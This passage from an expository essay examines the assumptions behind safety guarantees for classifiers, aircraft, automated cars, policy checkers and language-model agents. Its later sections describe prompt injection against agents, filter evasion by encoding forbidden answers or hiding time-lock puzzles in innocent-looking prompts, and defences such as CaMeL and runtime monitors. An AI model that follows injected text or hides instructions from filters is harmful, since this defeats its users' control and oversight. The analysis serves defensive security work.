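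This check would reject the night-time images, on which the candidate classifiers disagree. But it would accept the second town, because its guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct in both environments. A program can check the share of disputed images from the data, but the existence of a correct candidate depends on the world and remains an assumption.

Early versions of this method were allowed to reject after the slightest change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) develops versions that accept small shifts. It also connects them to learning with rejection, in which the classifier rejects individual images instead of a whole environment. If a car's network rejects an image, the car must still act, so rejection is useful only if a safe action is available.

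### A guarantee that weakens in a new environment

Peper and colleagues instead use a three-step method to transfer a proof from one environment to another and quantify how well the new environment fits the old model.

They first divide the possible states into small tiles and record many of the network's estimates in each tile. Suppose that 20 of 200 estimates in one tile fall into a certain range. The true probability is probably near 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%. The model, called an interval Markov decision process, keeps the whole interval instead of a single number, so it represents every system whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

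A model checker then finds the worst case, choosing the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. The result is a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a journey is safe. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α, the guarantee for the original environment is

confidence of at least 1 − α that (probability of a safe journey ≥ 1 − β).

For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new journeys and use Bayes' rule to find which probabilities are now plausible in each tile. The share of these probabilities that lies within the old intervals measures how well the tile still fits the old model. If the whole new system fits the old model with probability 1 − γ, then 1 − γ replaces 1 − α in the guarantee, and they do not need to repeat the proof of 1 − β.

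The first case study is a simulated agent that must come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in at most 100 steps, without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The agent knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the target's. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates in each and α = 0.05, the verified probability of success was at least 0.69 from (0, 0) and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). These bounds are cautious, since the agent succeeded on every journey in four later sets of 1,000.

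Those four sets came from an unchanged environment and gave values of 1 − γ from 0.65 to 0.78. Peper and colleagues then shifted the estimates of the target by 2.45 to 3 units in ten further environments. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and 1 − γ was zero in all ten. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not say conclusively whether those environments still fitted the model, and an engineer would most need help with these cases.

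In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to half a unit raised the safety bound from 0.036 to 0.9998 but lowered 1 − γ from 0.464 to 0.406. The choice of α involves a similar trade-off. A smaller α widens the intervals, so a new environment fits more easily, but the worst case within them is worse.

The second case study is the mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures. Peper and colleagues used 1,008 tiles with 100 pictures each, and verified that the car would reach the top within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. However, both starting states they report are close to the top, with the car already near its maximum speed. They checked the fit on 50 new runs with the same amount of noise, so this study does not show how the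 method responds to a changed environment.

The reported values of 1 − γ are also weaker than the guarantee suggests. Each is the median over all tiles, so up to half of the tiles may fit less well. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result, and they state their theorem for a more conservative version. The theorem requires every tile to fit the model at once. If each of 576 tiles fitted independently with a probability of 99%, all of them would fit with a probability of about 0.3%. A similar problem affects α, which the published algorithm divides among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles.

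The method also requires independent journeys in the new environment, with enough visits to each tile. Engineers must know the true state as well as the network's estimate at each step, so they need a second, more accurate instrument. The vehicle has to make these journeys before anyone knows whether it is safe there, which in practice means using a safety driver or a closed track. The environment must also stay as it was during the test. If the journeys took place in September and fog arrives in November, engineers need new journeys in the fog before they can measure the fit.

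## People as part of the environment and as a source of input

Many guarantees depend on people as well as sensors. A proof may assume that people behave in a certain way, that what they tell a system is true, or that the system interprets their words as they meant them. Each assumption can fail while the others hold. For example, a hospital's drug pump may be safe only if a nurse answers its alarm within a minute, enters the patient's correct weight, and has her instruction to "halve it" interpreted as she meant it, as halving the dose rather than the time between doses.

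### Pilots who did not respond as assumed

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots' behaviour. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at steep angles of attack. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. According to a 2020 staff report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor falsely indicated a steep angle, the pilots had to notice the unwanted movement and counter it. They could do this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. To stop it for good, the pilots had to use two other switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

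According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS activation, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. On this basis Boeing classed such an activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

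CBS News reports that the assumed response time was about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the condition "catastrophic". On the two flights that later crashed, the first nose-down movement lasted nine or ten seconds, so a pilot that slow would have responded only after it ended.

Boeing also tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the controls become heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this, so the pilots faced none of the other alerts it would set off.

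The crew of Lion Air flight 610 faced several warnings at once on 29 October 2018. The left sensor's reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right one's. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but not the last few, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them which switches to use.

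After the crash, the FAA issued instructions that described the fault and the procedure. According to the chairman of the House committee, the FAA had expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow them and react correctly within ten seconds (AIN, 2019). On 10 March 2019, the same kind of sensor fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The recorded data suggest that the crew did cut the power to the motor, but the stabiliser had already moved so far that they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the plane crashed, the power was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

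The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for the impact" of multiple alerts on pilots. The sensor fault required a quick response from the pilots, but it also set off alerts that made a quick response less likely. The fault was a common cause, like the water that froze two vanes on the Airbus near Perpignan, but it affected both the software and the pilots who were its backup. The NTSB based these findings on preliminary information and acknowledged that training and experience also affect how pilots respond.

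According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that its assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already noted that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

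### A distance rule for automated cars

Airlines train their pilots, but the developer of an automated car cannot train the other people on the road. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with explicit assumptions about them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They aim instead to guarantee that the automated car will never cause one.

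For one car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate by up to a, and it then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's braking distance.

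Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values for cars to regulators. As an example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second every second. The smallest safe gap is then

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake after its response time, and by the definition of a safe distance it either regains one or stops without a collision. The same reasoning then applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these rules for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other.

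The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 instead of 8 in the example, it stops 11.25 metres sooner, and the rear car hits it at about 38 kilometres an hour. The rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are. Its designers could drop the assumption and treat every car ahead as stationary, but the required gap would double to about 111 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose values that balance safety against usefulness.

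RSS makes similar assumptions about pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 metres per second squared on acceleration and braking. Such a person could move 0.25 metres while speeding up and another 0.25 while stopping, so the car must be able to stay half a metre away. For someone running at 10 kilometres an hour, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same values yield only about 5. On some roads the car may assume that pedestrians will stay on the pavement or wait at a red light. It may also assume that nobody will jump out from behind a parked car.

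Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relies on assumptions about how pedestrians behave, and real pedestrians sometimes break them. Children run after balls, and adults cross against the lights. The defense of RSS is that its guarantee concerns responsibility for accidents, and that human drivers also have to make reasonable assumptions about others. The car must still brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the car has priority. It must also swerve or brake to avoid an accident caused by someone else's mistake if it can do so without causing another. But if a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

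Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can prove that there will be no collisions only if everyone follows the rules. Without that precondition, it proves only the weaker result that the car is not to blame for a collision, and a pedestrian may be just as badly hurt. The number of such collisions depends on how often people exceed the limits RSS assumes for their behavior, which researchers would have to measure on real streets.

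### Identity, authority and purpose

People also supply information that a system may be unable to check. Suppose a hospital's computer gives details of lethal drug doses only to doctors who need them to treat a patient. A user types that she is Dr Lee, has permission to see the details, and is treating a poisoning.

Credentials can support the first of these claims. If Dr Lee signs the request with a private key, the computer can verify that the sender could use her key, as it can for sensor data. To conclude that Dr Lee sent the request, the hospital must also assume that she has not lent or lost the key, that the issuer checked her identity properly, and that nobody else used her computer after she logged in.

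A program can partly check a doctor's authority to see information from records. If the hospital lets any account on a certain list see the information, the program can decide from the list alone whether she qualifies. That is a condition on the data, but whether the list is up to date is a condition on the world, because she may have left her job yesterday. A medical board can also sign a statement that she holds a licence, and the program can check that the board has not revoked it, but the board can revoke a licence only for misconduct it knows about.

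No issuer can certify a doctor's purpose in this way. A board can examine her knowledge and an employer can look up her contract, but neither can observe what she intends to do with the answer, and she may change her mind after reading it. If she signs a statement of purpose, the signature proves only that someone with the key signed it. A doctor who wants to poison a patient can have the same credentials and type the same words as one who wants to treat a patient. The two are a mixed pair in the argument from identical readings, so no program can distinguish them by the request.

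Such a statement can still be useful evidence. Few people with medical licences are poisoners, so the licence makes it more likely that the request is honest, and a penalty for false statements may deter some of the rest. The hospital can also check related facts, such as whether Dr Lee has a poisoned patient in her care, although a poisoner might have one too. Where evidence is not enough, designers can try to make safety depend less on the purpose of the request. The computer could withhold any information that is dangerous if misused, or the hospital could require a second doctor to approve each request. The hospital would then have to assume that the second doctor checks carefully.

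### Translating language into logic

A system can also misinterpret an honest statement. This matters for services that promise mathematical proof about ordinary language, such as Automated Reasoning checks from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which companies use to check a chatbot's answers against their written policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses.

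An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. A language model first translates the policy into a set of logical rules, M, which human experts can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, the service produces three separate translations of the exchange into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether

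M ∧ P ⊨ C,

which means that the conclusion is true in every case where the rules and the premises are true. If so, the service reports the answer as valid.

The solver can find mistakes that language models miss. In one example, a park charges $50, with discounts for older visitors and for the low season, and sells credits that cover part of the fee. An older visitor asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it is not. Two language models accepted this answer, but the solver found that a visitor who first buys $15 worth of credits for $9 can get in for about $35.34, so the answer does not follow from the policy.

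This proof starts from M, P and C, so it applies to the chatbot's actual answer only if M expresses what the policy means and P and C express what the user and the chatbot meant. Nobody can prove either precondition, because the policy and the conversation have no formal definition to compare the translation against. The same problem arose with the pedestrian in the camera image.

An and colleagues measured how often the whole process goes wrong by running 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions. No human had corrected the translated policies.

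| Translations used | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 317 | 27 | 814 |
| Three that agree | 169 | 10 | 962 |

With three translations, 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. An and colleagues subtract this share from 100% and report a "soundness" of 99.4%. But the service approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It also approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that more cautious services score higher on their measure. They chose it because companies want to know how likely a request is to lead to a wrong approval. The error rate among approvals, about one in 18, is more relevant to a customer who has received an approved answer.

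These figures do not measure translation accuracy separately, but the wrong approvals almost certainly come from faulty translations or mistakes in the test's labels, because the solver's deductions follow strictly from its input. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also almost half the correct ones. This requirement cannot remove an error that all three translations share, and a shared error is likely when the original wording is misleading.

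Some translation errors also leave the solver's verdict unchanged until a particular case arises. If a policy gives a discount to people over 65 and the translation gives it to people aged 65 or over, the verdict is wrong only for someone who is exactly 65. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions a method for detecting such errors, but it relies on a trained model, so its results are evidence rather than proof.

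Human experts can improve the translation. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test included only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, so even a true error rate of 15% could plausibly have produced no errors. The people correcting the policy also had access to about two thirds of the tests. They found that the policy itself was unclear in one place, where it offered a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours without saying whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. No translation of that sentence could be simply correct until the airline decided what it meant.

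Even a perfect translation does not make the premises true. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who may hand in homework late because of "a fake doctor's note". The service might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. AWS also warns that the service does not detect text written to manipulate a language model.

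### People who adapt to the system

Jackson noted in *Software Requirements & Specifications* (1995) that a machine and its surroundings, including people, influence each other. An assumption about people can therefore be true when engineers test it and become false because the system is in use.

A study in Munich in the 1980s measured how drivers respond to anti-lock brakes, which automatically keep a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can steer while braking hard. A taxi company fitted them to some of its cars and left them out of otherwise similar ones. Over several years, the cars with anti-lock brakes did not have significantly fewer accidents. Observers who rode as passengers found that the drivers of these cars drove less carefully, for example by taking bends more sharply, which apparently offset some of the brakes' safety benefit. A test of the brakes on a closed track,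 with drivers following instructions, could not have revealed this change in behavior. One taxi fleet is too little evidence to establish how large the effect is among other drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that even if engineers confirm that a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of a car's driving software, it may be wrong about the next version. The new version may do something unusual that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction because the old version never provoked it.

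Pedestrians may adapt to automated cars too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people on foot look for signs that a driver has seen them, and that a car without a driver gives no such signs. Pedestrians might therefore become more cautious, or they might become bolder if they learn that automated cars always brake for them. In that case, more of them would step out at distances that RSS treats as unreasonable. Engineers can't tell which will happen from measurements made among human drivers, so they would have to measure pedestrians' behaviour again once automated cars are common, and after any update that noticeably changes how the cars drive.

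## Text input to language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or changing a calendar, and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads its user's request as well as emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. A guarantee about the agent's behaviour therefore needs the precondition that every instruction the agent follows comes from someone entitled to give it.

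Prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction, breaks this precondition. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which injected text could leak data without any action by the user.

### The same words from different people

If Ana types "Please move Friday's lunch to one o'clock" to her agent, the agent should change her calendar. It should do the same if the sentence arrives in an email from Priya, a colleague whose scheduling requests Ana has told it to handle. If a stranger sends the email, the agent should at most mention it to Ana. If Ana asks for a French translation of the sentence, the words come from her but are not an instruction to move the lunch.

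The right action depends on who wrote the sentence and what role it plays, and neither can be determined from the seven words alone. For a program that sees only the words, Priya's email and the stranger's are a mixed pair in the argument from identical readings. Other data can help to tell them apart. The mail server can record which account sent the message, and Priya can sign hers, though her signature has the same limits as any other. A claim of authority inside the email adds little, because anyone can type one. Ana may also lie to an agent that has correctly identified her, but that is a separate problem from injection.

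Developers mark each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some sources priority over others. But the model receives all the parts as one sequence of words and word fragments, any of which can influence its output. Training makes the model likely to respect the markers, but nothing in the computation forces it to.

### How a database keeps data out of its commands

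Databases once had a similar problem, and engineers found a construction that solves it. Suppose a clinic's program looks up a patient's phone number by pasting the surname into a command written in SQL, the standard database language:

```
SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name early, so the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. Here the lookup merely fails, but someone who chooses the text carefully can make the database run a different command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command with a gap in it:

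```
SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses this command first and receives the surname separately, as a value to compare with the stored surnames. The parsed command depends only on the template, so it is the same for every surname, even one that consists entirely of SQL. The guarantee therefore needs no precondition about what the surname contains, but it does require that the programmer never pastes text into commands.

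A language model interprets the email by the same process that it uses to interpret the request, so it has no such gap to fill. Developers can instead filter the model's input or output, but several theoretical results limit what filters can do.

### Input languages that are too expressive

Any program that checks its input must decide whether the input belongs to the set the program was designed to handle. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats this set as a formal language and relates security to the computing power needed to recognise it. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise messages made of fixed-length fields. Recognising nested data, such as lists inside lists, requires additional memory. For the most expressive languages, recognition is undecidable, like the halting problem.

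SQL shows how a language can become too expressive for the checks on it. Programmers often tried to block malicious input with pattern-matching rules, which are too weak to recognise nested queries. SQL later gained recursive queries, which let it express any computation, and Sassaman and colleagues consider validation hopeless from that point on. Even then, a parser can decide whether a query is grammatical, though no program can determine in general what the query will do when it runs.

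A filter can also fail if it interprets the input differently from the program it protects. Sassaman and colleagues describe tests of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Given one certificate that listed several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted two others, and Firefox accepted every possible name. A program can decide whether two sufficiently simple grammars define the same language, but the problem is also undecidable for more expressive grammars. Nobody has the two grammars needed to compare a filter with a language model in this way.

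The undecidability results assume inputs of unlimited length, and they don't apply if designers choose a simple input language, as Sassaman and colleagues recommend. For SQL, they would define the small subset that an application needs and generate a parser from that definition. An agent's designers can sometimes do the same. If the agent needs only a date from an email, ordinary software can check for eight digits in a fixed order and reject everything else. The date may still be wrong, but it can't contain a sentence. This method doesn't work for an agent that has to accept arbitrary English, because no grammar separates valid English input from malicious English input.

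### Judging text by its meaning

Many filters try to block text based on its meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that the text may contain a program, and by Rice's theorem no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length, but decades of work on virus detection suggest that the problem is still hard within those limits.

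They therefore proved another result, about outputs of limited length. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to reveal whether a merger will go ahead, and a user tells the chatbot to answer "sunny" for yes and "rainy" for no. A filter that checks only the reply treats it as a remark about the weather, but the user learns whether the merger will go ahead.

The proof generalises this trick. Given some permitted outputs and an equal number of forbidden ones, some reversible code g turns each forbidden output into one of the permitted ones. If the model can apply g and the user may know how to reverse it, any of these permitted outputs might be an encoded forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to treat encoded forbidden text as forbidden, so the filter must block these outputs, which contradicts the assumption that they were permitted. A consistent filter must therefore permit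 everything or block everything.

This theorem makes strong assumptions. The model must be able to apply any reversible code, and the filter must have no information about which codes the user can reverse. Models make mistakes with complicated codes, although they make fewer when they can use tools to run programs. The requirement on encoded text is also so strict that nobody could approve a weather forecast without knowing every private code the reader might use. The theorem does not cover filters on the input, and a filter that checks the user's request as well as the reply could detect the user setting up the code about sunshine.

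Glukhov and colleagues accept that a very restrictive filter can work. If a bank limited its assistant to 50 prepared replies, no unexpected text would reach a customer, but the choice of reply could still convey up to log₂ 50 (about 5.6) bits of information. They also describe how a user could collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful, which a check on each reply would miss. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring.

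Even a perfect judge of meaning would not be enough to establish the precondition about entitlement. The stranger's request to move lunch is harmless, but the stranger has no authority over Ana's calendar.

### Prompts that a filter has no time to decode

Filters usually have to use much less computation than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers could exploit this difference. It proves that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

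One proposed puzzle uses repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it ten times, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. A person who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, and Euler's theorem lets that person replace the exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut remains fast, but as far as anyone knows, people without the primes must do the squarings one after another. The puzzle's maker can use the answer to encrypt a message.

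The attacker then disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A language model writes by choosing each word at random according to calculated probabilities. The attacker has a model write an innocent prompt, but replaces the random choices with the puzzle's digits, which look random. The target model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden instruction. A filter that has to finish before the puzzle can be solved cannot distinguish the digits from random ones. Unlike a mud-covered sensor's reading, the prompt contains the information the filter needs, but the filter cannot extract it in time.

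If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to much slower filters and needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ball and colleagues prove a related theorem about filters on a model's output. The theorem covers even filters that run longer than the model, in settings where neither the model nor the filter can directly determine whether an output is harmful.

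All these theorems prove that certain models exist, but not that any deployed model solves time-lock puzzles hidden in its prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They respond that in 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This example is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it isn't evidence about how often real filters fail.

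The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that no fast filter comes with a guarantee for every model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, since a particular filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model. The results also do not rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings, filters as powerful as the model (though someone would then have to establish that the filter can be trusted), or designs that limit what the agent can do with untrusted text instead of trying to recognise bad text.

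### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot rewrite

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a design of this last type, called CaMeL, and presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It restores much of the separation that databases have. Suppose Ana asks her agent to send the guest list to the restaurant whose email address Priya gave in her latest message. One language model, which sees Ana's request but none of her emails, writes a short program:

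```
email = latest_email(sender="Priya")
address = extract(email, "the restaurant's email address")
send_email(to=address, attachment=get_file("guest list"))
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls another language model, which reads Priya's email and returns an address. This second model has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.

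The interpreter also labels every value with its source and the people allowed to see it. Any value computed from others inherits their labels, so `address` is labeled as coming from Priya's email. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. Ana's policy might allow the guest list to be sent only to her existing contacts, unless she approves another address.

Write q for Ana's request and d for the untrusted data. The first model computes the program from q alone, so

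program = p(q), whatever d contains.

An instruction hidden in Priya's email therefore can't add a line that deletes files, just as a surname can't add a command to the clinic's query. If the program has branches, the data may influence which of the written steps run, but it can't change the steps themselves.

This property alone would not protect the guest list, because injected text could still lead the second model to return the wrong address, and the fixed program would then send the list there. To prevent this, the interpreter checks every action against the policies before carrying it out, so no action can violate a policy, however badly either model performs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design treats the language model as a black box and resists new forms of injection better than defences that search for suspicious phrases. The paper contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox,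 which gives or denies an agent access to a whole service. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. These figures measure useful work, not the share of attacks stopped, so the guarantee reduced task completion by about seven percentage points on this benchmark. The reduction would be larger for an assistant whose users often make open-ended requests. If Ana tells her agent to do whatever Priya asks for in an email, no model can write the whole program without reading that email.

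CaMeL's guarantee also has preconditions, mainly that the request is trustworthy. If Ana pastes a paragraph from a web page into her request, the first model reads it as part of her instructions. The mail system must also label senders correctly. If a thief takes over Priya's account, the thief's messages will be labeled as Priya's.

The policies must be right as well. A policy that lets the guest list go to anyone at Ana's company does not stop a dishonest colleague. If the policies are so strict that Ana has to approve dozens of actions a day, she may start approving them without reading. Whoever writes the policies also faces McCarthy's qualification problem.

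The interpreter has to enforce the labels correctly. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, this form still has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, a program can jump to another line when an error occurs, and whether the error occurs may depend on private data. The paper suggests building the labels into the language's type system, so that software can reject a faulty program before it runs.

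Some harms involve no forbidden action. If Ana asks for a summary of an email, text injected into the email may make the summary false, and displaying it breaks no policy about sending files. CaMeL limits the agent's actions, but Ana may still act on the false summary.

### How often injection succeeds

Most agents rely on training and filters instead of a proof, so their developers measure how often attacks succeed. OpenAI separates direct injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect injection, in which the malicious text arrives through a tool, as in the case of the stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the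 time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

OpenAI published test results for the successor model, GPT-6 Sol, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October 2026. According to Cross, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If the tests were comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months.

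Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported prompt-injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

A rate of about 3% doesn't mean that 3% of emails will take over an agent, since most emails contain no attack. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 2.87%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be

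1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Older figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show that real attempts are not independent. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would almost certainly succeed. But the measured chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because some test cases were much harder to attack than others. Added safeguards reduced it to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded even without safeguards, so a single percentage for a model can hide large differences between its uses.

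The attacks in a test are also only a sample, and real attacks don't come from the same source. OpenAI generated its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. This is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks, but a person who studies the released model may find something GPT-Red missed and then use it on every agent built on that model. Exchangeability, which the statistical bounds for camera networks required, fails here because attackers repeat whatever works.

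## Checking preconditions while the system runs

When engineers cannot prove a precondition in advance, they can add a runtime monitor, a component that checks while the system runs whether the precondition appears to hold. If the check fails, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop. Monitors work from data, so they too cannot distinguish between situations that produce identical readings. But they catch many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, and they let engineers use controllers that nobody can verify.

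### A simple controller behind a complex one

The usual design, often called the Simplex architecture, has four parts. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, drives the machine well but is unverified. A fallback controller does less but is simple enough to verify. A monitor examines each action that the complex controller proposes, and a switch passes either that action or the fallback's to the motors and brakes.

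The proof relies on a set R of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, R contains every combination of distance and speed from which the car can still stop in time. Engineers prove a different property of each simple part:

- Fallback: from any state in R, it keeps the machine safe and in R.
- Monitor: it accepts an action only if the machine will stay safe until the next check and still be in R then.
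- Switch: when the monitor rejects an action, the fallback takes over at once, and the complex controller has no other route to the brakes.

Every accepted action keeps the machine in R, and so does the fallback. By induction, a machine that starts in R is always safe, however badly the complex controller behaves. The proof still assumes that the monitor receives the machine's true state and that the monitor's equations for predicting the next state describe the real machine.

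### ModelPlex

Engineers could write the monitor's test by hand, but they might get it wrong. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the test from the safety proof. *Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, explains the method using the example of a car on a straight road.

The car is at position p with speed v, and an obstacle stands at position o. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. A disturbance, such as a slope or a gust of wind, can add up to D to the car's acceleration, so in the worst case the car slows at a rate of only B − D. The controller may accelerate only if the car could do so for the full T seconds, with the worst disturbance, and still stop before the obstacle:

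o − p > vT + ½(A + D)T² + (v + (A + D)T)² / 2(B − D).

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, with T = 0.5 seconds, A = 2, B = 8 and D = 1. It could cover 10.4 metres while accelerating and another 33.0 while braking, so the obstacle must be more than 43.4 metres away.

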